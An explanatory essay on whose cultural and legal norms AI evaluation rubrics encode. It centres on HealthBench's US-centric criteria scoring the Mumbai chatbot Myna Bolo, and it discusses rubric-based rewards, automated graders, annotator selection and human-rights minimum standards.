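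## Whose norms does a benchmark write in?

Rubric writers can assume the wrong country just as models can, and an answer may then lose points for getting the country right. This happened in 2025, when researchers tested a chatbot for women in Mumbai. Letting local experts write the rubric would have prevented several of its mistakes, but local experts have interests and blind spots too.

### An Indian chatbot marked with HealthBench

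The Myna Mahila Foundation, a charity in Mumbai, built the WhatsApp chatbot Myna Bolo to answer questions about sexual and reproductive health from women in an underserved community in the city. Dey, S and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rubric*, used a language model to find 637 HealthBench conversations on the subject, and gave the chatbot the 330 that consist of a single question. It answered 244 and could not respond to the other 86, mainly because they concerned places outside its knowledge base, such as Egypt and Germany, or needed specialist knowledge. HealthBench's automated grader gave the 244 answers consistently low scores, although local health workers had rated several of them highly.

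One user asked whether she could breastfeed in public and what the laws were. Myna Bolo replied that India has no specific law against it, that people generally accept it, and that a shawl can give privacy to a mother who feels shy. The criterion gave points for mentioning that US law protects breastfeeding in public, which does not help a mother in Mumbai. But the question names no country, so a general chatbot that answered only for India should also lose points. Myna Bolo could assume India because its users live there. A fairer criterion would be "states the law where the user lives, or asks where that is".

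Another user asked which fish are safe in pregnancy. Myna Bolo recommended rohu and katla (two Indian carps), pomfret, salmon and sardines, with hilsa in moderation, all well cooked. According to the paper's appendix, the criterion required a list of seven fish to avoid because of mercury, including tilefish, orange roughy and shark. Dey and colleagues object that these are largely examples from the American market. Several are, but people on India's west coast also eat shark, and Myna Bolo didn't name any fish to avoid. Mercury is as dangerous in India as in the United States, so only the criterion's list of species needed to change. The main text quotes another criterion for the same question, a list of safe fish, so it is unclear which one the chatbot lost points on.

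The clearest case is a question about the cost of an IUD, a contraceptive coil. Myna Bolo's answer was that it is free in government hospitals, that private doctors' fees vary, and that a pharmacy charges about 150 to 300 rupees (less than $4) for the device. The criterion required the answer to explain that insurance often covers the full cost, and that without insurance it can reach $1,300, or occasionally $3,500. A woman in Mumbai who relied on the American figures might decide that she couldn't afford contraception that her local public hospital provides free.

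The study is weak evidence of how common such mistakes are. The two reviewers who analysed the answers were co-authors, and three of the seven authors are affiliated with the foundation that built the chatbot. The study presents seven cases but no count of how many of the 244 answers lost points this way. One of the seven cases has little to do with India. In a question about "heavy bleed 48", the chatbot's answer treated 48 as a number of hours, while the rubric treated it as the woman's age.

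Some of the low scores may also be deserved. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she felt depressed, cried every day and couldn't sleep well. Myna Bolo told her that this was normal, suggested turmeric milk, meditation and chamomile tea, and advised her to see a doctor if the feelings didn't go away. The criterion required examples of prescription drugs, such as sertraline. Dey and colleagues reasonably object that a chatbot shouldn't suggest these without a consultation. But the "baby blues" usually pass within about two weeks, so a woman who is still crying every day needs a prompt check for depression and a question about thoughts of self-harm, wherever she lives. The answer would probably have failed a better criterion too.

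### When a rubric becomes a reward

A faulty criterion can do more harm in training than in testing. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to give the kind that scored well. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether a legal memo is good. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how developers use rubrics to extend this training to subjects without such a check.

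In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model in training wrote 16 answers to each question. A second model graded them against a rubric for that question, and the training algorithm then made answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. In the simplest version, an answer's reward is the share of the rubric's points it earns.

Suppose the breastfeeding rubric gives 5 points for a clear and supportive answer, 3 for practical advice and 4 for mentioning US law. A good answer about India earns 8/12, or 0.67, and the same answer with a sentence about US law earns 1. If half of the 16 answers include that sentence, the average is 0.83. The answers that include it score above the average, so training pushes the model towards including it, wherever the user lives.

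Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on another 1,000. The model scored 34.8% when its training rewards came from a grader using the physicians' criteria, and 23.9% when the grader rated each answer without a rubric. Rubrics therefore work well as rewards, but the test questions came from the same benchmark, so some of the gain may reflect those physicians' preferences rather than better medicine. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) also used HealthBench for training, with 4,000 examples. Both studies trained small open models to test a method, and neither was designed to measure whether the models picked up national habits, so the size of that effect is unknown.

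### What automated graders miss

A human grader from Mumbai might have questioned the insurance criterion. An automated grader can apply the criterion to thousands of answers without anyone reviewing it again, and the evidence suggests that such graders are poor at detecting cultural mistakes on their own.

*JuICE* (2026) tested this on 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice written by AI for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Native speakers and two language models marked passages as culturally or linguistically wrong, and the native speakers then checked the models' marks and one another's. In one story, a character in Bangladesh sits in a coffee shop, although local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Another describes jasmine as a pleasant city smell in Indonesia, where people associate it with funerals and ceremonies.

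The best automated grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached an F1 score of 0.51. It found 55% of the confirmed errors, and 46% of the passages it flagged matched a confirmed error. No grader caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found first. The six best graders caught 38% to 69% of plain factual errors about a culture, but only 19% to 31% of the cases where an answer left out essential cultural context.

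The graders' true performance may be somewhat better, because an error counted only if all the human checkers agreed on it, so some of the graders' "false alarms" may have been real mistakes. Most of the annotators also came from university communities, and older or less educated readers might have marked different passages. But the graders' weakness with omissions matters for legal work, because a German memo that leaves out a warning every German partner would expect may contain no false sentence for a grader to catch.

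Asking a grader directly about culture doesn't seem to help much. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), six models answered yes-or-no questions about the same AI answers in six languages. One question was whether the answer took account of the cultural cues in the user's request. The table shows how well the models agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

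| Question to the graders | Violence, crime and similar topics | Regulated advice and automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse to answer? | 0.89 to 0.93 | 0.05 to 0.60 |
| Was the answer culturally sensitive? | −0.04 to 0.03 | 0.10 to 0.25 |

For violence and crime, agreement on cultural sensitivity was no better than chance. When the researchers looked closely at one grader's verdicts in English and Hindi, they found that it sometimes judged whether the answer contained any cultural references and sometimes whether it avoided stereotypes. The study had no human verdicts to compare with, so it can't show which graders were right. But it suggests that "is culturally sensitive" is a bad criterion, because it leaves a grader much more to interpret than a criterion like "says that government hospitals provide IUDs free".

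### When the local standard is the problem

Indian experts would have corrected the insurance criterion, but the choice of experts matters too. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examines 20 benchmarks of cultural knowledge, values and bias. It criticises designers for treating countries as cultures, a few annotators as representative of everyone, and majority votes as correct answers. It argues that an annotator's choices reflect that person's own relationship with a tradition, not the whole tradition. The paper covers a hand-picked set of benchmarks and doesn't measure how much scores would change with different annotators.

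Small panels can make countries look more different than they are. Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, asked five lay people in each of 12 countries whether AI replies showed faults such as stereotyping. The majority verdict was the same in all 12 countries on only one of 11 questions. Yet the result could be similar even with no national differences. If 70% of people in every country would give the same verdict, a panel of five would reach that verdict about 84% of the time, and all 12 panels would do so only about 12% of the time (0.84¹²), which is close to one question in 11. The raters in each country also judged different scenes, because a model had adapted them to the country. Automated graders agreed best with people in countries such as Nigeria, where the raters agreed among themselves, so some apparent errors about a culture may reflect disagreement within it.

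Treating a country as one unit makes more sense in law, because a statute binds people whatever their culture. AlKhamissi and colleagues accept that the nation can be a useful category for regulation. But *MyCulture* (2025), a benchmark for Malaysia, describes many earlier international collections as "monocultural at the national level", and legal benchmarks can have the same problem. Malaysia's Muslims follow Islamic family law, with its own courts, while other Malaysians follow civil statutes, so a single criterion for "Malaysian divorce law" would be wrong for millions of people.

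Larger panels can cover more of this variety. For IndQA, a benchmark in Indian languages, local experts wrote the grading criteria and ideal answers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA*. The 261 experts included journalists, linguists and scholars, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Unveils IndQA to Test AI Reasoning in Indian Languages* reported. They far outnumber Myna Bolo's two reviewers, but educated professionals may still want different answers from those a domestic worker would find useful.

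In medicine, Dey and colleagues noticed that HealthBench's ideal answers were often very long, sometimes several hundred words, and read like clinical guidelines, while the women in their user research preferred brief next steps and warning signs. Lawyers also have a financial interest in what a rubric rewards. A rubric that gives points for "advises the user to hire a lawyer" on even the simplest question protects the profession's income, whether or not it helps the client.

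Governments may also want to influence which norms a benchmark uses. *GYROval* (2026) reports that developers increasingly have to check that a model follows local norms, because of state-funded "sovereign" models and national rules. If a ministry pays for the model and also chooses the people who write the test, official preferences can become the national standard. The test might then reward an answer that discourages a minority shareholder from suing a state-owned company, even though the law allows the claim.

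Some researchers worry that adapting to local values could lower safety standards. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) had five older models answer an international survey of values. Three models then judged whether the answers breached the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models least aligned with Western countries were 2% to 4% more likely to breach it. The judging models found breaches in 15.6% of answers from BLOOM, the least Western model, compared with 11.9% for GPT-4.

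The other results fit that conclusion less well. Llama 3, one of the more Western models, had a higher rate (14.7%) than Qwen, one of the less Western ones (14.0%). Under the human rights declaration of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, GPT-3.5 did worst, with 16.7%, and BLOOM had 14.2%. The judging models were also wrong in about 9% of the cases that people checked, more than the gap between the best and worst models. The study is therefore a reason to test localised models for safety, but it doesn't show that localisation makes them less safe.

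### What the law is and what good advice is

Local rules should decide the answer when the question is what the law says. A memo on an English company has to apply Rule 21.1, even if the grader thinks shareholders would be better off with a poison pill. The same applies to laws the grader considers unjust. If a gay man asks whether he can live openly with his partner in a country that criminalises same-sex relationships, he needs to know the law and the penalty. An answer that only affirmed his rights could put him in danger.

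Agreeing on what else the answer should contain is harder. *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers* (2024) contrasts two approaches. Cultural relativists hold that moral standards come only from a person's own culture, so a chatbot's support for gay people could change with the country. Under a human rights approach, the chatbot's support stays the same everywhere and only the facts it gives change. Relativists have good reason to worry about powerful countries imposing their values. But a rubric that followed the relativist approach strictly might reward an answer for telling the man that his relationship is wrong, even though he belongs to his culture as much as his critics do.

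Local opinion can also differ from local law. According to the survey data in Zhou and colleagues' study, only 23% of respondents in Tajikistan said that a man is never justified in beating his wife. If ordinary people there wrote a rubric by majority vote, it might reward advice that treats the violence as partly excusable. But Tajikistan has had a law on preventing family violence since 2013, and a Tajik lawyer who represents abused women would probably write a very different rubric.

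In a milder conflict from the Myna Bolo cases, a woman whose period was almost two weeks late asked whether this was normal. The chatbot mentioned stress, weight, diet and exercise before it mentioned pregnancy, and suggested a test "if there's a chance". The rubric required it to recommend a test explicitly if she was sexually active. Dey and colleagues defend the chatbot's wording as respectful in a society where sex before marriage is taboo. But an unmarried woman who can't ask her family has the most to lose if she misses the hint. Health workers in Mumbai could reasonably disagree about which wording is better, and no statute would settle the question.

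Company lawyers face a similar problem with small payments to customs officers. Local managers, and perhaps local graders, may see these as a normal cost of doing business. A company that also operates in the United Kingdom could face prosecution there, because its Bribery Act has no exemption for small payments that speed up routine work. Under a good rubric, a memo would gain points for explaining both the custom and the legal risk, but lose points if it treated the custom as permission.

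### Testing the safeguards

Publishing information about the graders helps readers see whose judgement they are relying on. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) audited SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of 4,326 short factual questions, and found that 2.70% of the questions (about 117) came from one rater's interest in the founding dates of Colombian places or institutions. Counting questions by country would make the benchmark look more international than it is. Counting them by rater would show that one person was behind the Colombian questions.

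For a legal benchmark, useful details would include where each grader qualified, what kind of clients they represent and who paid them. A lawyer who usually acts for employers may judge a dismissal differently from one who acts for workers. Publishers would have to keep the details fairly general, because in a small country a specialism and years of experience may identify someone. Disclosure also doesn't change the criteria. The Myna Bolo paper says that its reviewers were co-authors, so readers can discount their opinions, but readers still don't know what independent reviewers would have decided.

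Linking each criterion to a dated source makes errors easier to find. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, warn that HealthBench's reliance on expert opinion could build in regional biases. They propose basing rewards on clinical guidelines with recorded versions, and allowing exceptions for local conditions. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) reports a check of this kind on a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional. Of the benchmark's 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in an authoritative guideline, 67 didn't appear in the guideline cited, and 28 contradicted it. For the other nine, the guideline noted a lack of evidence or consensus.

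Those 28 criteria are easy to miss without a source to compare them with. Each criterion needs a label for the place where it applies as well as a source, because an American statute would fully support the breastfeeding criterion. The table shows how a publisher could divide four of the Myna Bolo criteria.

| Question | Part that applies everywhere | Part to set locally |
|---|---|---|
| Breastfeeding in public | States the law where the user lives, or asks where that is | The rule itself |
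| Fish in pregnancy | Warns about fish high in mercury | The species on sale |
| Cost of an IUD | Explains what the user is likely to pay | Public and private prices |
| Depression after birth | Urges a prompt check and asks about self-harm | Helplines and where to find care |

Someone could misuse labels by calling the question about self-harm "Western" and deleting it. One protection would be to allow a local change only if its author cites a local law, price or other condition that differs from what the original assumes. This rule would remove the American insurance prices and keep the question about self-harm. It would offer little protection against a government, which can pass a law and then cite it.

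For that reason, some people want a few common requirements that no local version can remove. OpenAI does something similar with its products. *Our approach to localization* says that the company's rules for model behaviour apply everywhere and limit what local versions can change. Those rules, set out in the *Model Spec* (2025), describe human safety and human rights as paramount.

Human rights are the usual proposal for a shared minimum standard. Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that governing a territory doesn't give anyone the right to decide how people use AI there, and that different cultures can support human rights for different reasons. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) also treats human rights as a baseline that communities can build on.

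In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023), Varshney argues that companies in powerful countries practise a form of colonialism when they impose universal moral rules on everyone's models. He includes Anthropic's use of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in its constitution for Claude. His objection is strongest when one company sets the minimum rules alone. It would have less force against minimum rules based on what the Universal Declaration shares with the African, Arab and ASEAN human rights documents, although governments had a large part in writing those too.

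Researchers can test models against such a floor. For *UDHRBench* (2026), experts examined 4,496 answers to questions covering all 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But people don't always agree on what counts as a breach, so a floor is best limited to clear cases. Zhou and colleagues' two human annotators disagreed on 12% of the answers they checked, including some about not wanting drug addicts as neighbours.

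Human rights are rarely relevant to a question about a poison pill, so a minimum standard for corporate law could instead require that a memo doesn't invent cases, hide a conflict of interest or recommend a step that the governing law forbids. Lawyers in Delaware, London and Frankfurt could probably agree on those requirements, even though they would disagree about which steps the law forbids.

The floor should also have its own pass-or-fail result. If a memo earns all 50 points for local law but fails a 10-point floor criterion because it invents a case, its combined score is 50/60, or 0.83, which looks good. A separate result would show readers that the memo failed the floor despite full marks for local law.
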